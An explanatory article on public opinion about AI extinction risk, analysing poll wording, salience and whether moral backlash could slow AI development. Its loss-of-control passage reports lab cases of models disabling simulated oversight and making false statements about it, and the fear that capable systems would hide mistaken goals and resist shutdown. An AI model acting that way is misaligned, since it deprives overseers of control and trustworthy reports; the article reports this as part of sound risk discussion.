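# Public understanding of AI extinction risk, and whether a moral backlash could slow AI development

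## What the question is and why it arose

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans, either because people misuse it or because it acts outside human control. For a long time, the idea was discussed mainly by novelists and a few computing pioneers. In 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a warning about it. By September 2026, after a researcher publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, Axios was describing it in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* as a live question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. Some writers expect the fear to turn into moral condemnation strong enough to slow AI development, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023. This prediction is mainly about the public, so it could be right or wrong whatever AI turns out to do.

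### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, applies the term only to a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. According to the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. Neither term implies that the system is conscious or wants to harm anyone.

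People in the field often ask one another for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, often extinction. The number is less exact than it looks because people use it to mean different things. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put a 10% to 20% chance on human extinction, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hinton, since things could go really badly with most people still alive. Estimates also differ in the period they cover and in whether they assume that AGI will be built. Someone at an AI lab who says 10% may mean little more than that they are deeply uncertain about something without precedent, but people outside the lab interpret it as they would a one-in-ten chance of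 a plane crash.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Misuse means using AI to kill on a scale the user could not have reached without it. Biological weapons are the usual example. Bengio and colleagues describe AI models that write laboratory instructions, correct failed procedures and supply some of the know-how that people otherwise gain only through laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Sceptics reply that an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult work by hand. Direct tests are rare, partly because running one might break the law or a weapons treaty. Killing everybody would also take more than a weapon that kills many people, and evidence about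 laboratory help doesn't show whether AI could help someone go that far.

Loss of control can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions: the system is capable of defeating oversight, it has a propensity to do so, and it has been deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The propensity, which puzzles newcomers, can arise in training, when developers reward certain behaviour and the system picks up a different goal from the one they meant. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but the fear is that a far more capable system would conceal a mistaken goal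 and resist shutdown because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Small versions of this have appeared in the laboratory, where models told to achieve something "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for long enough to escape human control.

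That judgement is a year old. By December 2026, the strongest systems work as agents that carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Axios counts cyberattack skills and the ability to speed up AI research among the past year's largest advances. The second contributes to the scenario researchers fear most, in which AI improves AI faster than people can follow.

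### How the idea reached the public

Fiction depicted artificial minds that threatened people long before the technology existed. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a man makes a thinking creature he cannot control. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network uses nuclear weapons against humanity. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, seriously raised this worry, but most people had no practical reason to share it until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone with a browser could talk to a machine.

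The first big public appeal came four months later, the same month OpenAI launched a stronger model, GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general or to products already on sale. The Decoder named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

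The letter's signatories were concerned about propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", though the letter does not use the word "extinction". They also argued that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". No pause followed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, had suggested a possible obstacle, which was that companies might welcome a pause but still feel pressure from competitors to carry on.

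On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the chief executives of three companies that were building AI systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

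The sentence does not call for a pause or a law, or demand anything of a particular company, which probably helps explain why such prominent people signed it. Its purpose was to make the subject easier to raise in public. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble about how hard it could be to voice concern about the most severe risks. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the topic further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can express in public without losing their standing.

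In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand than in its pause letter. Its superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed it. The requirement for public buy-in was new; the pause letter had appealed to laboratories and governments.

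### From belief to slower development

A signature costs little, and so does a "yes" to a pollster. For public fear of extinction to slow AI development, six things would have to happen, each leading to the next:

1. People believe that AI could end humanity.
2. They worry about it, so that the thought comes to them without a pollster's prompting.
3. They make it a priority and rank it with the other things they want from politicians, such as lower prices or better hospitals.
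4. They condemn AI development as morally wrong, where before they might have called it rash or badly run.
5. Their condemnation puts pressure on a chokepoint, a resource that AI development needs and that opposition could restrict: talent, money, suppliers, sites or legal permission.
6. Development slows, because the companies cannot find a way round the restriction.

Whether people treat a worry as a priority depends on its salience, meaning how much it is on their minds and affects their votes, rather than what they say when asked about it. Even a sincere and widely shared opinion can have no effect on an election because hardly anyone thinks of it when voting.

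Moral condemnation differs from ordinary opposition. A resident who objects to a data centre because it will raise her electricity bill has a practical complaint, which a cheaper tariff might settle. If she comes to think that the people inside are doing something wicked, a cheaper tariff would not address her objection. Moral stigma means treating an activity, and the people who take part in it, as morally tainted. It can exist within a small circle, such as one researcher's friends. A moral backlash is broad public condemnation of AI development as wrong, with social, economic and political penalties for those who pursue it.

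Any of these links can fail while the one before it holds. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety's sentence appeared, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put it to 2,407 American adults online and adjusted the answers to match the national population. An estimated 59% agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. Yet an estimated 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Some of that gap comes from the questions, since a person can quite consistently want governments to guard against extinction and expect no trouble from AI this week. But this is also what a broken link looks like from the inside. Most people endorsed a grave sentence that someone else had written, and went on feeling much as they had felt before. Rethink Priorities had asked the same question about worry in April. If one picked a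 respondent at random from each poll, the chance that the June one was the more worried came to 52%, where 50% would mean no change at all. (Three or four days is admittedly a short time for a news story to sink in.)

Public pressure can also reach a chokepoint without starting from fear of extinction. Axios notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation. A town council can reject a data centre because of the local grid without any of its members having a view on extinction. A slowdown in AI development would therefore not by itself show that fear of extinction had caused it. A refusal in one town also doesn't show that development has slowed if the company can build in the next county.

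### Risk, belief and effect

In arguments about AI extinction risk and public backlash, people often conflate three questions: whether the risk is real, whether the public believes in it, and whether public belief changes what companies do. The answers are independent, because the public can be wrong about the risk in either direction, and companies may or may not respond to what the public believes.

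Opinion polls cannot settle whether the risk is real, because that depends on the technology and how people will deploy it. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

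Critics of the extinction story often attack its source. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story on everyone else. If so, that would help explain why the public believes it and give a reason for suspicion, but the story could still be true. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. Someone could accept all of that and still think extinction is a serious possibility. The Future of Life Institute said roughly this to similar critics in 2023, calling present and future harms "not mutually exclusive challenges".

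AI companies' customers give them little reason to stop. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, in which 53% rated the destruction of humanity by AI as at least somewhat likely. Among those who had used AI chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. The two groups may not be the same people, but a customer who fears AI and keeps using it brings in the same revenue as any other. Companies may have more to fear from AI researchers. In a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, and researchers can withhold their labour, which companies find hard to replace.

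## How polls measure fear of AI extinction

In polls since 2023, the share of people who fear or expect human extinction from AI has ranged from 4% to just over half. Most of that spread comes from question wording effects, which are changes in answers caused by how the pollster phrases the question rather than by what people think. These effects are so large on this subject that a percentage means little unless the reader also knows the question.

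### Four ways of asking

Pollsters have tried to measure at least four different things. YouGov (2026), a polling company, asked Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. The magazine The Argument polled voters and reported the share who thought extinction likely (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked which one cause was most likely to lead to human extinction. Their organisation, Rethink Priorities, asked people in Britain to name causes of extinction without showing them a list.

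| What it measures | The question | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | How concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov: 1,099 US adult citizens, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Judged likelihood | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument: 3,008 US registered voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% say likely |
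| Likeliest cause | Which one of several causes is most likely to end humanity | Elsey and Moss: 2,444 US adults, 14 April 2023 | An estimated 4% choose AI |
| Unprompted mention | List three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years | Rethink Priorities: 1,452 British adults, 31 July to 2 August 2024 | An estimated 9% name AI |

These results can all be right. Someone can think that AI might well kill everyone and still consider nuclear war the likelier cause, which was the answer 42% gave in Elsey and Moss's poll. Asking people for the likeliest cause compares AI with other threats, but doesn't measure how probable they think any of them is. AI's share also rises when people can choose more than one cause. When YouGov (2025) let 1,128 Americans choose up to three in August, 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence" and 55% chose nuclear war.

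Elsey and Moss point out that respondents could take "concerned" to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Extinction is about as bad as outcomes get, so a person who thinks it very unlikely can still reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". The response scale matters too. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in July and August 2025 were concerned about "AI dominating humans". Domination is milder than extinction, which must account for some of the difference. But Verasight also offered three grades of concern (extremely, very, somewhat) and only one way of being unconcerned, "not at all", whereas YouGov also offers "not very concerned". On Verasight's scale, the closest option for someone mildly sceptical was "somewhat concerned", which 28% chose.

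Answers to questions about likelihood depend heavily on whether the question sets a deadline. In April 2023 YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity at any time, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. In the same month Elsey and Moss asked about fixed periods, and estimated that 22% of Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 9% within 10. Their scale also included "slightly likely", so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, but the deadline probably made some difference. The Argument's 27% looks low beside the 53% who told Yahoo News/YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and it is hard to believe that half of those people changed their minds in eight months.

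An open question is the most demanding test, because respondents have to think of AI themselves. In 2023, about 17% of British respondents picked AI from a YouGov list, nearly twice the share who wrote it down for Rethink Priorities a year later. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38% picking it from the list and 58% naming it unprompted. Rethink Priorities attributes the climate result to the number of answers people gave, since almost all of its respondents named three causes, while YouGov's picked about two on average. But giving more answers should also have raised the share who named AI, and that share was lower.

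Rethink Priorities offers two guesses about why it didn't. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. Elsey and Moss had tried to test the second possibility in 2023 by asking respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years. People who hide their own view have less reason to hide their guess about other people's. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held the view themselves. The gap could mean that some people were holding back, but it could equally mean that people overestimate how many others are worried, and there is no way to tell which from the poll.

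### YouGov's paired polls of April 2023

In early April 2023, days after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then whether they supported a six-month pause, and then how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. The pause question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those who answered, 19% were very concerned about extinction and 27% were somewhat concerned.

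An obvious objection was that anyone who had just read about profound risks to humanity would be primed to worry. The third question also assumed that AI could end humanity. After comments in the press and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the questions on extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years. It then listed AI as one of nine possible threats. Respondents could say that extinction by AI was impossible, and YouGov did not ask those who did how concerned they were.

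One in ten chose "impossible". The share who were concerned came out at 46% again, 18% very and 28% somewhat.

This is good evidence that the first result did not depend on a leading question, but it isn't conclusive, because YouGov changed several things at once and some of the effects may have cancelled out. For example, a list that includes nuclear war could make AI seem less dangerous, while a series of questions about the end of humanity could make people more pessimistic. The second poll did include one randomised test, on the pause question. A third of the sample read the original wording with the technology leaders' fears, a third read those fears alongside critics' replies, and a third read neither. Support for a pause varied only between 57% and 61%.

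AI ranked fifth among the nine threats, with 46% of respondents at least somewhat concerned about it ending humanity. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons and the same proportion about world war, followed by a pandemic at 53% and climate change at 52%. An alien invasion came last at 25%, but when YouGov asked Americans in 2025 for the most likely causes of extinction, only 2% picked aliens. Since a quarter of people express concern about a threat that hardly anyone considers a leading danger, some of the 46% concerned about AI probably don't consider it a leading danger either.

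Another odd result came from the general question near the start of the poll. Only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, though 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction from any cause includes extinction by nuclear war. YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, the common error of judging a specific story more probable than the broader event that contains it. A named cause is easier to picture. The same thing may have happened in February 2026, when YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about "a technology" ending the human race and 41% were concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. The gap is within sampling error, but the broader question should have produced the higher figure because it also covers nuclear weapons.

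The paired polls can't show whether concern has grown. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, and YouGov's question is one of the few on extinction that a pollster has repeated. The share of respondents who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. It was 37% in March 2025, 43% that June (YouGov, 2025) and 45% in spring 2026. With about 1,100 respondents per poll, a difference of five or six points is needed to make sampling error an unlikely explanation. The fall after 2023 and the later recovery were both large enough, but the one-point difference between 2023 and 2026 was not.

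Even this series has a flaw, because the extinction question moved. It came third in April 2023 but thirtieth in the published set in 2026, after questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons, conscious machines and whether respondents would rather leave decisions about deadly force to generals or to AI.

Differences between age groups are more consistent across question formats than the overall level of fear, which varies widely. In the second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Elsey and Moss asked about likelihood and also found that belief declined with age. When YouGov asked for up to three of the most likely causes in 2025, 21% of the youngest group chose AI, compared with 11% of the oldest.

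### Percentages and odds

Pollsters can avoid vague words like "somewhat" by asking for a number. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. An average of these answers would represent very few respondents' views.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, showed how fragile such numbers are. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed its estimates much after four months of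 argument. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 members of the public. According to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote a summary with the institute, they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, so they were not a cross-section of either country.

The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The institute then showed them the known probabilities of other events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

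A 2% chance is 1 in 50, so the second answer, 1 in 30 million, was 600,000 times smaller than the first. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die). A 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government that believed the first estimate would treat AI as one of the worst dangers it faced, but it might reasonably put other problems first if it believed the second.

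The ratio between the two risks barely changed with the format. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. People seem to have had a rough idea of how AI compared with the total, but very little idea of how small either risk was.

The answer of 1 in 30 million shouldn't be taken as what people really believe, because anchoring, the tendency to drift towards whatever numbers are in view, can push answers down as well as up. People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number between 1 and 99, while people shown a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million tend to give something tiny. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes a follow-up in which his team removed the rarest events from the list. Several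 respondents gave the lowest probability still on it, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small. The original experiment also changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show how much of the drop came from each.

Well-informed people have the same trouble. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and extinction. When pressed for a number, she said maybe 15%. That matches the median from Rethink Priorities' American survey, though no one knows how many of those respondents also considered their answer optimistic.

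At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the test with its specialists or superforecasters, whose median estimates for extinction by AI were 3% and 0.38% respectively. Specialists who have thought about the question for years should be harder to sway, but that is an assumption. Surveys of AI researchers also do not always ask about the same outcome as polls of the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave each participant one of three wordings, all of which covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Its results therefore include the possibility that humanity survives under the permanent control of machines, which YouGov's figure excludes.

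### General unease about AI

The longest-running polls leave extinction out altogether. Pew Research Center asks whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), with 3,488 US adults, 52% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and 52% by August 2023. It has hardly moved since. (There is a 2021 reading of 37%, but Pew worded the question differently that year.)

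Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm than good" rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Readers would think opinion had just turned against AI if they looked only at Gallup, but that it had not changed for three years if they looked only at Pew.

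| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending the human race | 46% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% |

Neither series shows a net change from 2023 to 2026, but they differ in between, probably partly because Pew asks how people feel about AI and Gallup asks whether it does more harm than good. A person who finds that a chatbot helps with her tax return may stop thinking that AI does more harm than good, yet still be more concerned than excited about having more of it in her life. If her nephew then loses his job to the chatbot, her answer to Gallup can change back while her answer to Pew stays the same. The middle option also matters. It is chosen by 52% of Gallup's respondents and 37% of Pew's, so a slight change of mind can move more people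 into or out of Gallup's negative group. Responses to YouGov's question about AI's effect on society, which resembles Gallup's, were volatile too. The share expecting a negative effect rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while Pew's figure was flat.

The polls' different starting dates add to the confusion. Pew recorded the jump between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, when most people first encountered the technology. Gallup's figures start in 2023, so they can't show it.

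How a poll describes AI can affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University described it to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected more good than harm. A few months later, Elsey and Moss left out that description, and 48% did. They also offered more answer options and surveyed three times as many people, so the description may not explain the whole difference. But it may have made Monmouth's respondents more pessimistic by reminding them of films in which AI goes wrong.

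This unease is not necessarily about extinction. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to leave the US with fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a rise from 56% to 70% in under a year on a similar question. In the Gallup series, opinion shifted most sharply among adults under 30, 47% of whom now see more harm than good in AI, up from 36% a year before. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) links that age group's wariness to worry about work. YouGov (2026) found that by July 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a view people can hold for reasons other than fear of extinction.

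The people most uneasy about AI in general may not be those who most fear extinction. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July of that year, found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative overall impact on the country over the next decade, compared with 54% of non-users. The two polls are three years apart, and regular users in 2023 were early adopters. Still, anyone who reads the Pew or Gallup series as a measure of extinction fear could mistake some of the more fearful groups for less fearful ones.

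### Agreeable answers, weak opinions and campaign polls

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, inflates agreement in any poll that asks people to agree or disagree. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 72% of 1,690 adults agreed that AI threatens human connection and authentic relationships. Some of them would very likely also have agreed that AI helps people to connect. A pollster can find out how many by giving half the sample the opposite statement. The June 2023 poll in which 59% agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority used the same format. YouGov's question about concern is less prone to this bias because it asks "how concerned" people are and offers a range of answers, rather than a statement to agree with.

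Weakly held opinions are the harder problem. Elsey and Moss worry about pseudo-opinions, answers that people make up on the spot because they were asked. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% said they were not sure how concerned they were about extinction, but others with no settled view presumably picked an answer anyway.

Pollsters can gauge how settled opinions are by asking the same people the same question twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania did this with 1,241 Americans, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. It used a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random, unlike YouGov's, which people volunteer to join. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the US barely changed, from 42% to 39%, but individuals' answers were less stable. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where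 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answers didn't help predict the second. The first answers therefore account for only about two-fifths of the variation in the second (0.64 squared is 0.41).

Some of that movement came from people really changing their minds over four months and some was more or less random, but much of it cancelled out in the total. A poll result can therefore stay flat while many people change their answers. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the country, which people can judge partly from their own lives. They have less to go on when judging extinction risk, so it would be surprising if those views were firmer.

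A campaign group that pays for a poll chooses the questions, their order and often which results to publish. Choosing which results to quote can distort the picture much more than slanted wording, which is what people usually worry about. YouGov's randomised pause question suggests that a one-sided introduction may add only a few points, whereas a group that wants the public to sound alarmed can accurately quote the 69% who worry about AI dominating humans, and an AI company can accurately quote the 4% who think AI is the most likely cause of extinction. A sponsor's sympathies don't reliably predict a poll's results either. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that exists to raise awareness of such risks, asked Americans to name the most likely causes of extinction without prompting, and about 7% mentioned AI, one of the lowest figures on record.

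### Britain, the Netherlands and the United States

The Observatory also put its open question to Dutch respondents, and about 11% named AI. Rethink Priorities' British survey used the same format and found 9%. The Dutch, British and American figures are all within four points of one another. The surveys differed somewhat in size and date, so the difference between the higher Dutch figure and the American one may be noise.

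British and American answers are also similar when people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. About 17% of British respondents chose AI in 2023, and 16% of Americans did in 2025. In both countries 55% chose nuclear war. Pandemics were at 29% in Britain and 26% in the US, and an asteroid was at 20% and 22%. The result for AI depends far more on whether the question is open or offers a list than on which of the two countries is surveyed. None of these surveys covered China, so they can't show whether the belief is common outside a few Western countries.

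### How many people believe it

In the countries with data, roughly one person in ten names AI unprompted when asked what could end humanity. This is the best available estimate of how many people already think of AI as a leading threat to humanity, and it excludes anyone who would have listed AI fourth. Many more people accept the idea once a pollster raises it. About a quarter of American voters say extinction by AI is likely, and somewhat under half of American adults say they are concerned about it.

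This evidence doesn't support the claim that most Americans expect AI to kill everyone, which depends on a question with no deadline and a generous definition of "likely". It also doesn't support the claim that the idea is confined to a fringe. There is no usable figure for the public's average p(doom), because three ways of asking for one have produced 15%, 2% and 1 in 30 million. On the only extinction question that has been repeated, American concern in spring 2026 was about the same as three years earlier. That result predates the public argument of September 2026, which gave people a new reason to think about extinction.

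## Why widespread worry is seldom a political priority

In mid-2026, 27% of American voters told The Argument that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and only 6% ranked AI among their two top issues. About 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. So about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else, and with rounding the two rates could be the same. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to treat it as a priority, and most of the voters who do treat it as a priority don't think extinction likely.

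### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Few people pick AI when pollsters make them choose between issues. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) covers 1,500 likely voters in battleground congressional districts, and Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) covers voters more generally. Pew Research Center (2026) let registered voters answer in their own words. In October, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, got a much higher figure for AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that result the day before the election.

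| Question | Pollster and date | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| The top priority for Congress | Navigator Research, May 2026 | 1% |
| Voters' two top issues | The Argument, May to June 2026 | 6% |
| The biggest issue facing the country | Puck, June 2026 | 1% (4% with second choices) |
| The one issue candidates should talk about | Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Under 4% |
| Among the most important issues in one's vote, several allowed | AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | 35% |

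The 35% is much less of a breakthrough than it looks, because respondents could name AI without leaving out any other issue. In the same poll, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Together with AI, those shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five.

The low figures all come from before the public argument about extinction in September 2026, and the October question was too different to show whether the gap has narrowed since. The election gives a rough upper limit on the share of voters who put AI first. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for everything else, including immigration and health care. AI may have gained a few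 points since the summer, but it did not become a leading issue.

Data centres were a higher priority for voters than AI in general. They were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But people may oppose data centres for reasons other than fear of extinction.

Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a priority for voters either. In a spring 2026 survey by Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% expected inflation to be. A member of Congress who hears this from her staff has little electoral reason to confront the AI companies.

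### How likely extinction must be to come first

One explanation for the gap is that voters would put extinction first only if they thought it more likely, which need not be a mistake. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought preventing human extinction from any cause was a priority for society and deserved far more resources than it gets, but they considered it only one of several important issues. The median American estimate was a 5% chance of extinction this century, and people thought the chance would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the highest priority.

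Most people evidently don't rank problems by expected deaths. Someone who did would put extinction first even at a probability well below 30%, since a 5% chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

The 30% threshold explains The Argument's result less well. People who call extinction by AI "likely" presumably put the chance above 30%, and by that standard they should rank it first. They may mean less by "likely" than the word suggests, which would fit with how much answers to such questions depend on their wording. Or they may have one standard for what society should do and another for their own vote. Coleman and colleagues asked what society should do, while The Argument's ranking is closer to how people decide their own vote.

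The participants' views on the relative importance of extinction were also hard to change with reasoned arguments. If the same is true of AI, campaigners could convince many more people that the danger is real without making it a higher priority for them.

### Death, exponential growth and everyday life

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that psychology explains why warnings about extinction have failed to make people demand regulation. They concede that they have no experiments showing the proposed mechanisms at work on AI. Their paper is partly a campaign plan, meant to find messages that will create that demand. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to get the public to act on AI risk, and a third author works at Blue State, a campaign agency.

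People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, a body of psychology the paper draws on, such reminders cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the message and clinging to what they already believe. A warning that everyone will die would therefore put off the people it was meant to persuade.

But some warnings of mass death have worked. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public. They explain that nuclear war was close to its audience's experience because many people had lived through the Second World War. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why the deaths in the film didn't drive viewers away. Fear of death also seems an odd explanation for the people in The Argument's poll, who had just told a pollster that extinction was likely.

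Another suggested explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's ability at some task doubles every six months. After five years it will be 1,024 times what it was. Someone who expects each six months to add the same amount as the first will predict that it will be only 11 times what it was. That person could easily conclude that dangerous AI is far off and that the issue can wait for a later election.

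Some survey evidence is consistent with this. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that people expected superhuman AI much later than AI as good as human experts, and that few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. But people who understand exponential growth could give the same answers if they doubted that progress would stay exponential. A better test would measure how well people understand exponential growth and check whether those who understand it least also give AI the lowest priority.

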